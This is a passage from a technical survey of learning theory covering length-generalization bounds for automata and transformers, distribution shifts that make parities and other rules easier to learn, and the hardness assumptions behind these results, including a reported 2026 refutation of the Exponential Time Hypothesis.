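The automaton for the first rule cycles through three states. The automaton for the second also has three states, one for new patients, one for patients with a single visit and one for everybody else. Both fit all records of up to three visits, as do two other three-state automata, and no automaton with fewer states does. The minimum-complexity interpolator therefore cannot distinguish the two rules until its data include records of four visits.

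Chen and colleagues prove that training strings up to length 2c − 2 are enough for automata with c states, which gives 4 for c = 3 and 198 for c = 100. Reaching any state takes at most c − 1 symbols, one more shows where the automaton goes next, and another c − 2 are enough to tell any two states apart. The clinic example also shows that the formula cannot be improved. For any c, one automaton can accept only strings of length c − 2 while another accepts all strings whose length leaves remainder c − 2 when divided by c, and the two first disagree at length 2c − 2.

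### When can a learner know that its strings are long enough?

A developer who knows that the true rule has complexity at most c may want to calculate a sufficient training length from c. Chen and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two programs give the same label to every string.

If we can calculate a sufficient length, we can decide whether two programs are equivalent by comparing them on all strings up to that length, because programs that agree on all of these agree everywhere. Conversely, if we can decide equivalence, we can calculate the length complexity. We list all pairs of programs of complexity at most c, discard the equivalent pairs, and try longer and longer strings on each remaining pair until one separates them. This search always ends, and the longest string it needed gives the length complexity.

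Context-free grammars fail this test. Such a grammar generates strings by replacing placeholders. For example, a grammar that may replace S with either 0S1 or 01 generates 01, 0011, 000111 and so on. A program can quickly check whether a grammar generates a given string, but no algorithm can decide whether two grammars generate the same strings, even if each replacement contains at most one placeholder, as in the example. The length complexity is still finite for every c, because there are only finitely many pairs of grammars to separate, but no computable function bounds it from above for all c.

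The learner also needs the limit on complexity. Without one, even a million examples of rejected strings would not rule out that the true rule accepts some longer string. The minimum-complexity interpolator may already be correct at that point, but the learner has no way to verify this from the examples.

### Transformers and counting programs

Transformers are the neural networks behind current language models. Theorists use C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting, to describe the rules transformers can compute. For example, a C-RASP program can check at each position whether the string so far contains more 1s than 0s.

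Chen and colleagues first consider programs that make a single comparison, accepting a string if a × (number of 1s) is greater than b × (length) + d. If a, b and d are whole numbers of size at most T, training strings of length O(T²) are enough. Two rules with T = 100 show why long strings can matter. One accepts a record if any test was positive, and the other if more than 1 per cent of tests were. They agree on every record of up to 99 tests but differ on a record of 100 tests with one positive.

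The paper's main theorem covers certain two-layer programs. The first layer has K heads, each of which checks at every position whether the share of 1s so far exceeds some threshold. The second layer counts how often these checks succeed. For these programs, strings of length T^O(K) are enough to extrapolate to longer ones.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) proves that there is no computable bound on the training length that suffices for C-RASP in general, even with two layers. The proof encodes equations in strings. If a string starts with n copies of x and continues with m blocks of n copies of z, it contains nm copies of z. A program can verify this multiplication by counting to check that every block has the right length. Combining such checks gives a program that accepts a string only if it encodes a whole-number solution to a given polynomial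 equation. Anyone who could calculate a sufficient training length could test all strings up to that length and find out whether the equation has a solution, which no algorithm can do for every equation.

This does not contradict the earlier two-layer theorem, because the programs in that theorem cannot use constant terms. They cannot check, for instance, that opening brackets never outnumber closing brackets by more than four.

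General C-RASP corresponds to transformers that round numbers everywhere except inside attention, the step that combines information from different positions. If a transformer rounds there too, it can count only up to a limit. Yang and colleagues prove that the length complexity is then exponential in the size of the program. With p bits of precision, a one-layer transformer can check whether a string contains at least 2ᵖ copies of a symbol. For p = 16, it rejects every string shorter than 65,536 symbols, so a learner trained only on such strings cannot distinguish it from a transformer that rejects everything.

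| Kind of rule | Measure of complexity | Sufficient training length |
|---|---|---|
| **Finite automata** | c states | 2c − 2 |
| **C-RASP, one comparison** | Numbers up to T | O(T²) |
| **C-RASP, two layers without constant terms** | Numbers up to T, K heads | T^O(K) |
| **Transformers that round everywhere** | Size of the equivalent C-RASP program | Exponential |
| **C-RASP, two or more layers** | Program size | No computable bound |
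| **Context-free grammars** | Grammar size | No computable bound |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the need for extremely long strings is one reason transformers extrapolate imperfectly in practice. However, the theorem concerns the worst program of each size, so it does not explain failure on any particular task.

A better predictor for single tasks is whether the rule has a C-RASP program at all. In the experiments in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), this criterion predicted extrapolation much more accurately than older complexity measures. Transformers extrapolated on one language that scores 12 on a standard measure called dot-depth, but not on another that scores 2. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives a polynomial-time test of whether a finite automaton's rule has a C-RASP program. In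 its experiments, transformers extrapolated reliably on rules that passed the test, but on the others their accuracy collapsed beyond the training length.

How well a learner extrapolates can depend on the language in which it measures simplicity. For example, an automaton needs only two states to compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s is even, so the seven strings of length at most 2 are enough to identify parity among all two-state automata. But parity has no C-RASP program, and transformers repeatedly fail to extrapolate it to longer strings.

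### How many strings does the learner need?

The theorems above assume the learner sees every string up to the required length. For automata with 100 states, that is about 8 × 10⁵⁹ strings, so even a modest length can require an infeasible amount of data.

For transformers that round everywhere, the required length can be exponential in the program size, so the number of strings up to that length can be doubly exponential. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, show that the learner needs far fewer. They describe long strings in compressed form, such as "a repeated 1,000 times, then b". Any two programs that differ disagree on some string whose compressed description has length polynomial in the size of the programs. The learner therefore needs only the strings with descriptions that short, and there are at most exponentially many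 of them.

This bound differs for two similar tasks. To check that a string contains more than k copies of a, a program only has to store k, so its size grows like the number of digits of k, and the sufficient number of strings is polynomial in k. To check that the number of a's is even and at most 2k, the program in the paper lists every allowed number, so the bound is exponential in k.

Zetzsche and colleagues trained the same four-layer transformer on both tasks for values of k from 2 to 64. On strings two to three times as long as the training strings, it was at least 93.8 per cent accurate on the first task for every k, but it failed on the parity task at moderate k. These results fit the predictions, but the exponential bound is only an upper limit and does not prove that bounded parity needs that many examples.

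Developers normally have a random sample of strings rather than a complete set, and can accept a few errors. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, analyse this case for transformers that round throughout their computation and receive no positional information. Such a transformer behaves like an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. To compare a trained transformer with the true rule, they combine both into one automaton of this kind, which enters a special state as soon as the two disagree. If the combined automaton's longest path has at most C steps, agreement on all strings up to length C implies agreement on all strings.

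A random string provides full information only if the combined automaton has reached a state it cannot leave. Until then, with s symbols to choose from, each symbol in the string moves the automaton forward with probability at least 1/s. The chance of reaching such a state within K symbols is therefore at least a(K), the probability of at least C successes in K trials that each succeed with probability 1/s. Henry and colleagues prove that the error on longer strings is at most a constant divided by N × a(K), where N is now the number of training strings and K is their maximum length. The following table gives the values for two symbols and C = 20.

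| Maximum training length K | a(K) | Strings needed, relative to the limit for very long strings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1,050,000 |
| 25 | 0.2% | 490 |
| 30 | 4.9% | 20 |
| 40 | 56% | 1.8 |
| 60 | 99.7% | 1.0 |

There is no guarantee for strings shorter than 20 symbols, however many the learner receives. Just above length 20, adding a few symbols to each string can reduce the number of strings needed by hundreds of thousands. Beyond about 40 symbols, adding more helps little. For real transformers, the guaranteed value of C is enormous because it depends on how many different numbers the transformer can represent. The theory therefore predicts the shape of the trade-off between string length and number of strings, but not realistic lengths.

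Henry and colleagues tested the prediction on transformers trained in the usual way, keeping only runs that fitted the training data perfectly. In one task, the network had to detect whether a word contained all 15 letters of an alphabet. If all letters are equally likely, only about three in a million 15-letter words contain all of them, compared with about 60 per cent of 50-letter words. Training on longer words greatly reduced the number of examples needed to handle test words five times as long as the training words. More complex rules required longer training words and more of them, as the bounds predict. The size of the trained network mattered less than the bounds suggest.

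### How long does it take to find the simplest rule?

Even when the strings are numerous and long enough, the learner must still find the simplest program that fits them. Pitt and Warmuth, in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial*, credit Gold (1978) with proving that this is NP-hard for finite automata when the learner receives an arbitrary set of labelled strings.

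It is easy to fit the training strings perfectly. The learner can build an automaton that accepts exactly the positive ones, but this automaton rejects every longer string. It is hard to find an automaton small enough that fitting the short strings guarantees the right labels on long ones.

The problem remains hard even if a slightly larger automaton is acceptable. Pitt and Warmuth prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find an automaton with fewer than mᵏ states, where m is the smallest possible number of states and k is any constant. Allowing extra states also increases the length of the training strings needed. If a learner may output an automaton with 10,000 states where 100 would do, the formula of Chen and colleagues requires strings up to length 19,998, instead of 198, to guarantee a correct result. Pitt and Warmuth's result does not rule out efficient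 PAC learning of these rules, because a PAC learner may output a much larger automaton or another kind of program.

If the learner has labels for every string up to some length, an algorithm by Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin finds the smallest consistent automaton in time polynomial in the size of the data. With data up to length 2c − 2, the learner can list, for each short string, which continuations lead to acceptance. Two strings with the same list lead to the same state, so the learner can work out the states and the transitions between them. When labels are missing, these lists have gaps, and the learner has to guess which strings lead to the same state, with each guess restricting the others. Angluin showed that the problem becomes NP-hard again if even a small fraction of the labels is missing.

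More data can thus replace a search, as in the class of Blanc and colleagues, but here the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of states. An automaton with 20 states requires about 5.5 × 10¹¹ strings, and the algorithm's running time is polynomial only in the size of that data set.

A teacher who knows the automaton could avoid the search and most of the data. For 100 states, the teacher needs at most 201 beginnings, which reach every state and show every move, and 99 endings, which tell all the states apart. Joining each beginning to each ending gives at most 19,899 strings. If the teacher arranges the labels of these strings in a table, the learner can identify the automaton by comparing rows. Random examples are unlikely to include all of these strings.

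## When does a different training distribution make learning cheaper?

A change of distribution can make learning easier. If a developer can choose the training inputs, or has data from several environments that differ in a useful way, simple averages can solve some problems for which nobody otherwise knows an efficient algorithm.

### Biased inputs reveal the variables in a parity

Consider records with 100 yes/no entries, where "no" is coded as +1 and "yes" as −1. The label is the parity of a hidden set of five entries, which is their product. There are about 75 million possible sets. If the inputs are uniform, meaning each entry is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the label has zero correlation with every single entry. Even a learner that has guessed four of the five gets no sign that it is close, so statistical query (SQ) algorithms and gradient descent struggle.

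Now suppose that only a quarter of the entries are "yes", so each has mean 0.5. The learner multiplies the label by one entry and averages the result over many records. If the entry is in the hidden set, it occurs twice in the product and cancels, leaving four independent entries whose product averages 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. If the entry is outside the set, the product has six factors and averages 0.5⁶, or about 0.0156. The learner computes this average for each of the 100 entries and keeps the entries whose average is above the midpoint of these two values.

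Sampling error in each average is about 1/√n for n records. With 1,000 records it is about 0.03, so relevant entries tend to rank higher, but the learner will probably misplace some. The table gives the approximate number of records needed to sort all 100 entries correctly with 95 per cent probability.

| Mean of each entry | Average for relevant entries | Average for other entries | Records needed |
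|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |
| **0.1** | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 4.5 billion |
| **0.5** | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 20,000 |
| **0.8** | 0.41 | 0.26 | 2,000 |

Once the learner has the hidden set, it can label any record, so its rule is correct under every test distribution. Wrong labels only shrink the averages, by a fifth if 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, so the method also works for noisy parities, where Gaussian elimination fails.

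Larger hidden sets need a stronger bias. With 25 relevant entries and a mean of 0.5, even the larger average would be only 0.00000006. *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* (Medvedev, Attias and colleagues, 2026) gives a training distribution that works for hidden sets of every size. Half of the records are uniform, and in the other half each of the d entries is "yes" with probability 1/d. At a fixed noise rate and accuracy, about d² log d records and d³ log d steps are then enough for any test distribution.

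The shift reduces computation but requires more data. For a parity of 25 out of 50 entries with 5 per cent of labels wrong, the two averages are 0.169 and 0.156, and telling them apart takes about 250,000 records. An exhaustive search would need only a few hundred uniform records, but it would have to consider 1.3 × 10¹⁴ sets.

### Neural networks need uniform inputs as well

*Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) proves that gradient descent on a two-layer network can learn sparse parities from a suitable distribution. The label is the product of a small hidden set of the input's ±1 entries. Half of the inputs are uniform. In the other half, the entries in the hidden set are all equal and the rest are random. If the hidden set has an odd number of entries, the label in this second half equals their common value, so the average of label times entry over all inputs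 is ½ for entries in the set and 0 for the others. Linear predictors on fixed features cannot learn these parities unless the number of features or the size of the weights is exponential. However, producing such inputs requires already knowing the hidden set.

Biased inputs avoid this problem, but Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, found that networks trained only on strongly biased inputs fit them perfectly and still make errors on uniform ones. If one entry in 50 is "yes", a record with 50 entries contains one "yes" on average, compared with 25 in a uniform record. The biased data is therefore also consistent with a rule that uses one parity for records with few yeses and a different parity for the rest. The learner with the cut-off can ignore this possibility because it is designed for rules that are a single parity, but a general-purpose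 network is not.

Cornacchia and Mossel train the network on biased inputs first, so that it finds the relevant entries, and then on uniform ones. They prove that this takes polynomial time for parities of any even size.

*Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) shows that the order of training examples can matter even when the data set is fixed. If a tiny share of the inputs is biased, a network that sees these first learns a parity of bounded size in about d steps. On randomly ordered data, any network of similar size trained with noisy gradient descent needs at least about d² steps. But the faster result requires a very large data set. In the paper's example, the biased share is below d⁻⁴, which for d = 100 is one input in 100 million, and the guarantee then requires more than ten billion examples in total.

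Medvedev and colleagues argue that the mixture of training inputs matters more than their order. They trained a two-layer network for a million steps on a parity of 25 of the 50 input entries. It learned to predict well on uniform inputs when half of its training inputs were uniform and half were biased, but not when all were uniform or all were biased.

A shift that helps one training method can harm another. According to *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025), a one-layer transformer can learn a parity from unbalanced inputs in a single gradient step. But when it learns from worked intermediate steps (a chain of thought), a larger shift always makes the result worse.

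Including intermediate steps in the training data can also make learning easier. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified transformer can learn a parity with its steps written out and then, as training removes the steps one at a time, learn to compute the parity directly. In experiments on a related task, tracking the state of a simple machine, accuracy on unfamiliar inputs fell as training removed more steps.

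### Choosing the distribution without knowing the rule

For rules other than parities, giving every entry the same bias may not work. Suppose the label equals the second entry if the first is "yes", and the third entry otherwise. If all entries have the same mean, the label's average is the same whether the first entry is "yes" or "no", so correlations with the label don't reveal that the first entry matters.

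In *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) draw a separate random mean for each entry. The second and third entries then almost certainly have different means, which makes the first entry detectable. They prove that when training and test inputs share the random bias, a two-layer network can use about d² examples to learn any rule that depends on a small, fixed number of entries. Medvedev and colleagues extend this to uniform test inputs and noisy labels by mixing in uniform training inputs. They also state a version with one fixed training distribution, but in its proof they give all entries the same mean and overlook rules like the one above.

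The developer's choice of distribution has to be limited. If it may depend on the true rule, the frequencies of particular inputs can encode the rule, and a learner can read it off without any labels. Medvedev and colleagues call this "cheating", so they also study distributions that depend only on the class of rules and the test distribution. Letting the developer choose such a distribution at random is essentially equivalent to letting the learner request labels for a list of inputs that it fixes in advance. Known algorithms of this kind can learn DNF formulas when the test inputs are uniformly distributed. No algorithm of this kind can learn every rule that a small circuit can compute, because some of these rules are hard to learn even when the learner can base each request on earlier answers.

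If one-way functions exist, these gains are not always due to weak algorithms. Pérez-Guijarro (2025) proves in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* that, under this assumption, there are problems for which no efficient learner trained on the test distribution can do as well as one trained on a different distribution. The proof starts from a family of rules, one for each secret key, that no efficient learner can predict from uniform examples. It then changes the labels of a few inputs so that those labels spell out the key.

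With keys and inputs of 100 bits, uniform examples practically never include these 100 special inputs. If the training distribution contains only the special inputs, the learner needs about 520 examples on average to recover the whole key, and can then label every input. With unlimited computing time, the learner could also succeed with uniform examples. Pérez-Guijarro acknowledges that this case depends on a few unusually informative inputs and leaves open whether more natural cases exist.

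### What several environments can add

A developer who cannot choose the inputs may still have data from several environments. In *Learn to Expect the Unexpected*, Garg, Kalai and colleagues (2021) treat environments as random draws from a distribution. The learner receives several data sets, each from one environment, and needs a low average error on examples from new environments. Taking one example from each data set would give it independent draws from the overall mixture, so it could run an ordinary PAC learner on those. Garg and colleagues study what the learner can gain from the remaining examples in three settings.

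Under Massart noise, the probability of a wrong label can vary from input to input, up to a known limit below one half. Learning with this noise requires no more data than learning with constant noise at that limit, but Garg and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm for it in 2020, even for simple classes. They assume the noise rate is constant within each environment, as when each hospital miscodes diagnoses at its own rate.

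The learner sets one record aside at each hospital and trains a rule on the others, using an existing method for constant noise. It then replaces the set-aside record's label with the rule's prediction. The new labels are very likely all correct, so the learner can train its final rule on the relabelled records as if there were no noise.

This saves computation but requires many records per hospital. With 1,000 hospitals and an allowed failure probability of 5 per cent, each hospital's rule can be wrong on at most about one record in 80,000.

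A decision tree labels an input by following a series of yes-or-no tests to a leaf. The fastest known PAC algorithm for trees with s leaves and n variables takes time n^O(log s). Garg and colleagues assume that all examples in a data set reach the same leaf, but the learner is not told which one.

For each data set with label 1, the learner lists every condition that all the examples in it satisfy, such as "smokes" or "has no fever". It labels a new example 1 if the example satisfies every condition on at least one list. It never labels an example 1 when the true label is 0, because each list includes all the conditions that lead to its leaf. With s leaves, n variables and D data sets of m examples each, the expected error is below s/D + 2n/m. For 50 leaves and 100 variables, 5,000 data sets of 20,000 examples each are enough to bring the expected error below 2 per cent.

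This again saves computation but not data. The example uses 100 million records, while a learner that could search all trees would need fewer than 20,000. The assumption is also very strong, since it requires all the patients in a data set to have the same diagnosis.

**Feature selection.** Here, a different training distribution reduces the number of environments the learner needs. Garg and colleagues assume that some robust features determine the label and have the same distribution in every environment. They also assume that each robust feature's correlation with the label is above a threshold, while every other feature's correlation is clearly below it in more than a tenth of environments. The learner keeps the features whose correlation is above the threshold in every data set, then looks for a rule that fits the data using only those features.

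The number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features and does not depend on the required accuracy. For 1,000 features and a failure probability of 5 per cent, the proof's main condition requires about 116 environments. The method reduces the amount of data needed but does not make it computationally easier to find a rule that fits.

Garg and colleagues tested a variant on distinguishing lecturers' web pages from students' in computer science departments. They trained on 711 pages from four universities and tested on pages from 100 others. The variant generally had lower error than selecting features by overall correlation. One unreliable feature was the number 19, which was associated with students' pages because someone had downloaded many of them at 7 p.m. (19:00) and the files recorded the time.

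*Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a shift can reduce the data needed to learn a mixture of tasks, even when the tasks are unrelated. Suppose the error on each of two tasks is one divided by its number of training examples, and 90 per cent of test cases come from the first task. With n training examples in the same proportions, the average test error is 2/n. Taking only 75 per cent of the training examples from the first task lowers it to 1.6/n, because the rarer task gains more from additional examples.

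### What makes the extra data useful

When learning takes less computation, the additional data contain a signal that an efficient algorithm can use. Biased inputs give each relevant entry of a parity a higher average, so the learner can test entries one at a time instead of searching through sets of them. In the decision-tree setting, the division into data sets shows which examples belong together, so the learner doesn't have to search for that grouping.

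Additional environments do not always provide such a signal. In the NP-hardness proof of Gu and colleagues, two environments determine the invariant set, but testing variables one at a time does not reveal it. For the formula with nine clauses, the best coefficient on any single option is 1 in the first environment and 320.5/320 in the second, so every option looks equally unstable, whether or not it belongs to an invariant set.

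With Blum's one-way sequences, later strings provide no such signal, because a learner could compute them from the test string. Choosing other training inputs helps only if the developer knows the seed. Pérez-Guijarro's rules depend on the same cryptographic assumption but become easy to learn because the developer knows in advance which inputs have labels that reveal the key.

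## Which unproved assumptions does the hardness rest on?

Many of the hardness results rest on unproved assumptions of varying strength. Others need no unproved assumptions, but they cover only statistical query (SQ) algorithms or only whether a sufficient training length is computable.

| Premise | Results that use it | Which instances are hard |
|---|---|---|
| **P ≠ NP** | Low regret against bounded affine combinations, finding an invariant set, finding the smallest consistent automaton | Some instances for every polynomial-time algorithm, possibly very rare ones |
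| **One-way functions exist** | One-way sequences, training distributions that reveal a key | Nearly all random seeds or keys |
| **Noisy parity is hard** | Agnostic learning of parities | All hidden sets of a given size, with random inputs |
| **DNF formulas are hard to PAC learn** | PQ learning of conjunctions, TDS learning of halfspaces for arbitrary training distributions | Some formula and distribution for every efficient learner |
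| **None, but SQ algorithms only** | Parities, TDS learning of general halfspaces | Most hidden sets or directions |
| **None** | No computable training length for context-free grammars or general C-RASP | Some programs, with no claim about typical ones |

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. A proof that one-way functions exist would show that P does not equal NP. If P equalled NP, any efficiently computable function would be easy to invert, because anyone can quickly check a proposed inverse. There would also be efficient algorithms for noisy parity and for learning DNF formulas, and only the SQ bounds and the uncomputability results would still hold.

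### Worst cases and typical cases

If P differs from NP, every polynomial-time algorithm for the stable-set problem fails on infinitely many graphs, but different algorithms may fail on different graphs. The instances in hardness proofs can also be unrealistic. For example, Gu and colleagues' proof turns a nine-clause formula into a covariance matrix in which two conflicting options have a correlation of only 1/320. With 10,000 records per environment, the sampling error of an estimated correlation is about 1/100, so a developer could not tell from the data which options conflict. Identifying all the conflicts would take about 7 million records, and with fewer, the main obstacle in this instance would be statistical.

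One-way functions give hardness on typical instances, but nobody knows whether their existence follows from P ≠ NP. Cryptography requires generating hard instances together with their solutions, and this could be impossible even if NP-hard problems have some hard instances.

For noisy parity with uniform inputs, the worst hidden set is no harder to find than a typical one. Suppose an algorithm succeeds for only 1 per cent of the possible hidden sets of ten entries. A learner can shuffle the entries of every record in the same random way, run the algorithm, undo the shuffle and test the result on fresh records. Each shuffle turns the hidden set into a random set of ten, so a few hundred attempts will almost certainly find it.

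P ≠ NP would be a better basis for the hardness of learning because it is the weaker assumption. But it is difficult to use, because NP-hardness is about the worst case and a learner's error is an average over random examples. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao proved in 2008, according to Blanc and colleagues, that standard kinds of reduction from an NP-hard problem cannot show that a class is hard to PAC learn no matter how many examples the learner gets, unless a hierarchy of complexity classes above NP collapses. Most theorists believe that it does not. The NP-hardness results on environments avoid this barrier because the algorithm receives exact risks or covariances instead of random examples. The result on automata avoids it by requiring the learner to output a small automaton.

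### The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false

If P differs from NP, NP-hardness rules out only polynomial running times. The best algorithm for 3SAT with n variables might still take n^(log₂ n) steps. For 1,000 variables that is about 10³⁰, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for trying every assignment. Claiming an exponential gap requires a stronger assumption. The usual choice is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

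AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI independently refuted this hypothesis in October 2026. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. The proof has a formal version in Lean, a proof-checking language. OpenAI announced its own proof on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

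Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for n variables and m clauses as

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n/√log n).

The algorithm works for any fixed clause length and also counts the solutions. Fortnow adds that Impagliazzo, Paturi and fellow complexity theorist Ryan Williams will work with OpenAI to verify and study the proof. Simpler proofs followed within weeks. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

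The new exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, but a polynomial-time algorithm would need an exponent of order log n, so NP-hardness still excludes the same algorithms. Fortnow also points out that the result gives nothing new for some other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3SAT adds too many variables.

To translate the stable set problem into a formula, we give each vertex a logical variable that is true if the vertex belongs to the set, and add a clause for each pair of neighbours that forbids choosing both. A circuit of adders then counts the chosen vertices, which takes about two more variables per vertex. The formula has about 3n variables for n vertices, so the new algorithm finds a largest stable set in 2^o(n) steps, which ETH had implied was impossible.

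The hard instances in Gu and colleagues' proof become easier in the same way. If we treat conflicting options as neighbours in a graph, an invariant set corresponds to a stable set with one option from each clause. But this works only because the covariances in the proof have a simple pattern, so it does not give a faster search for invariant sets in general.

In other cases, the refutation removes the argument for a conclusion that, as Fortnow stresses, may still be true. For example, ETH implied that no algorithm can find a clique of k vertices in f(k) × n^o(k) steps, for any computable function f, and therefore that checking every set of k vertices is close to the best possible.

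### The new algorithms save nothing at realistic sizes

The exponent in OpenAI's bound falls very slowly as a fraction of n, the number of variables. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the exponent would still be about two thirds of n at 2¹⁰⁰ variables and would not fall to a tenth of n until about 2²⁰⁵⁰⁰ variables.

The actual algorithm differs from exhaustive search only on much larger inputs. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the version with the best bound searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^131071 (about 10^39456) variables and clauses. The version in the main text does so below 2^(10^10) variables. For Anthropic's algorithm, Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, puts the threshold at 10^10000 variables, and no computer could store a formula of any of these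 sizes.

These algorithms therefore don't help a developer find the best invariant set among 100 variables, but they weaken the case for assuming that a search over n yes-or-no choices must take time exponential in n.

### A learning gap that depended on ETH

Blanc and colleagues used ETH for the strongest version of their trade-off between examples and running time. Each rule in their class is built from a solution to a logical formula φ, encoded with an error-correcting code. On the input (φ, i), the rule outputs the i-th bit of the encoded solution, and on every other input it outputs 0. Because of the code, a learner can recover the solution even if a small share of the bits is wrong.

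The VC dimension of this class is 1. No two inputs can receive all four labellings. If they name different formulas, no rule labels both 1. If they name the same formula, only one rule can label either of them 1.

With unlimited computing time, a few hundred examples are enough for an error of 1 per cent. If at least 1 per cent of inputs have the label 1, then 460 random examples include one with that label with a probability of at least 99 per cent. That example specifies the formula, which the learner can then solve. If fewer inputs have the label 1, the learner can always predict 0 and be wrong on less than 1 per cent of inputs. An efficient learner instead reads the solution off the examples, and needs a number of them proportional to n, the number of variables.

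To show that efficient learners need more than a few examples, Blanc and colleagues use a learner to solve the formula:

1. Choose m random positions in the code. Nobody knows the right labels for them yet, so try all 2ᵐ possibilities.
2. Run the learner on each set of guessed labels, and decode its predictions into a candidate solution.
3. Check whether any candidate satisfies the formula. If the formula has a solution, one set of guesses is entirely correct, and the learner's predictions are then likely to be accurate enough to decode.

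Trying every set of guesses for m examples takes about 2ᵐ times as long as running the learner once. If an efficient learner needed only 10 × log₂ n examples, there would be n¹⁰ sets of guesses, and the procedure would take polynomial time. So an efficient learner needs more than any constant multiple of log n examples, unless RP equals NP. RP is the class of problems that can be solved by a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that may miss some "yes" answers but never gives a false one.

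The stronger version states that, for some constant δ > 0, any learner with at most δn examples needs 2^Ω(n) time. It assumes that even randomised algorithms cannot solve 3SAT in 2^o(n) steps. This assumption is also false, because the new algorithms are deterministic and deterministic algorithms are a special case of randomised ones. The conclusion is false too for the class built from 3SAT formulas, because a learner with a single example labelled 1 can find the encoded solution in 2^o(n) steps by fixing one variable at a time and running the new algorithm after each choice.

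An efficient learner may still need many more examples than suffice in principle. By the same reduction, if every algorithm for 3SAT needs about 2^(n/√log n) steps, an efficient learner needs at least on the order of n/√log n examples. For n = 1,000, n/√log₂ n is smaller than n by a factor of only about 3. But this bound depends on a new hypothesis about 3SAT in place of the refuted one.

Blanc and colleagues also state a more general version, in which an efficient learner needs about p(n) examples for any chosen polynomial p, although a constant number would be enough with unlimited time. It uses a different premise. Some problems that a machine can solve in T steps by guessing an answer and checking it must take 2^Ω(T) steps without guessing. This premise does not survive either, at least for the standard multitape Turing machine. Fortnow reports an observation by Bernardo Subercaseaux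 that such a machine can do without guessing in

2^O(T(log log T)³/√log T)

steps, which is less than 2^(cT) for every constant c > 0 once T is large enough.

The version based on RP ≠ NP is unaffected, and it extends to the mistake-bound model. Blanc and colleagues give a class for which no efficient learner achieves the optimal number of mistakes unless RP = NP. Their result needs a weaker assumption than Blum's theorem but also proves less. An efficient learner can still learn their class by making more mistakes, whereas Blum's theorem rules out learning his class efficiently with any polynomial number of mistakes.

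### One-way functions do not depend on ETH

We can write the problem of inverting any function as a logical formula with about one variable per gate in the function's circuit. A cipher with a 128-bit key uses thousands of gates, so the formula has far more variables than the key has bits, and trying every key is faster than solving the formula with the new algorithms. Even for a function whose circuit is hardly larger than its input, the new algorithms would only make the inversion time slightly less than exponential, and Blum's proof requires only that inversion take more than polynomial time.

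Individual cryptographic schemes can turn out weaker than their designers thought. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude can find mathematical flaws in cryptographic algorithms, not just errors in their implementations. One target was HAWK, a digital signature scheme under review at the US standards institute NIST. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack lowers the expected work for recovering a key in the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million. The attack still takes exponential time, and the two larger versions remain out of reach, although their estimates fall from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ gates and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² gates.

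If a similar attack worked on the generator behind a one-way sequence, a 100-bit seed might no longer be long enough. Blum's theorem would still hold, because it needs only one secure generator to exist. Noisy parity could provide such a generator. One function takes a hidden set, random records and random label errors, and outputs the records with their noisy labels. It is easy to compute, and if learning noisy parity is hard on average, it is also hard to invert.

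### What SQ lower bounds leave out

SQ lower bounds need no unproved assumption because they rely on errors in the answers to queries. As Maleki and colleagues explain, an adversary may change each average by about as much as random sampling error would. For a parity, the adversary can answer almost every query as if the labels were coin tosses. If the parity depends on a hidden set of five of 100 entries, 1,000 queries with a tolerance of 0.1 can detect at most about 100,000 of the 75 million possible sets. An SQ algorithm limited to 1,000 such queries therefore fails on more than 99 per cent of the sets.

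The bound does not apply to Gaussian elimination because the algorithm never computes an average. It adds individual examples modulo 2 and needs every label to be correct. If one label in ten is wrong, the probability that 100 examples are all correct is about 1 in 38,000. A learner with 100 entries can therefore still succeed by repeating the elimination on many random subsets of the data and testing each result. With 1,000 entries, the probability is about 10⁻⁴⁶, which is too small for repetition to help.

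Lattice methods use exact values in a similar way. They look for relations with small whole-number coefficients between real numbers. Suppose inputs with d measurements look Gaussian in every direction except a hidden one, along which only whole-number values occur. Many low moments can still match, so SQ algorithms struggle. But a lattice method can find the direction from d + 1 inputs:

1. Any d + 1 inputs in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation, λ₀x₀ + … + λ_d x_d = 0, and the learner can calculate its coefficients.
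2. The unknown whole-number values z₀, …, z_d along the hidden direction must satisfy the same relation, λ₀z₀ + … + λ_d z_d = 0.
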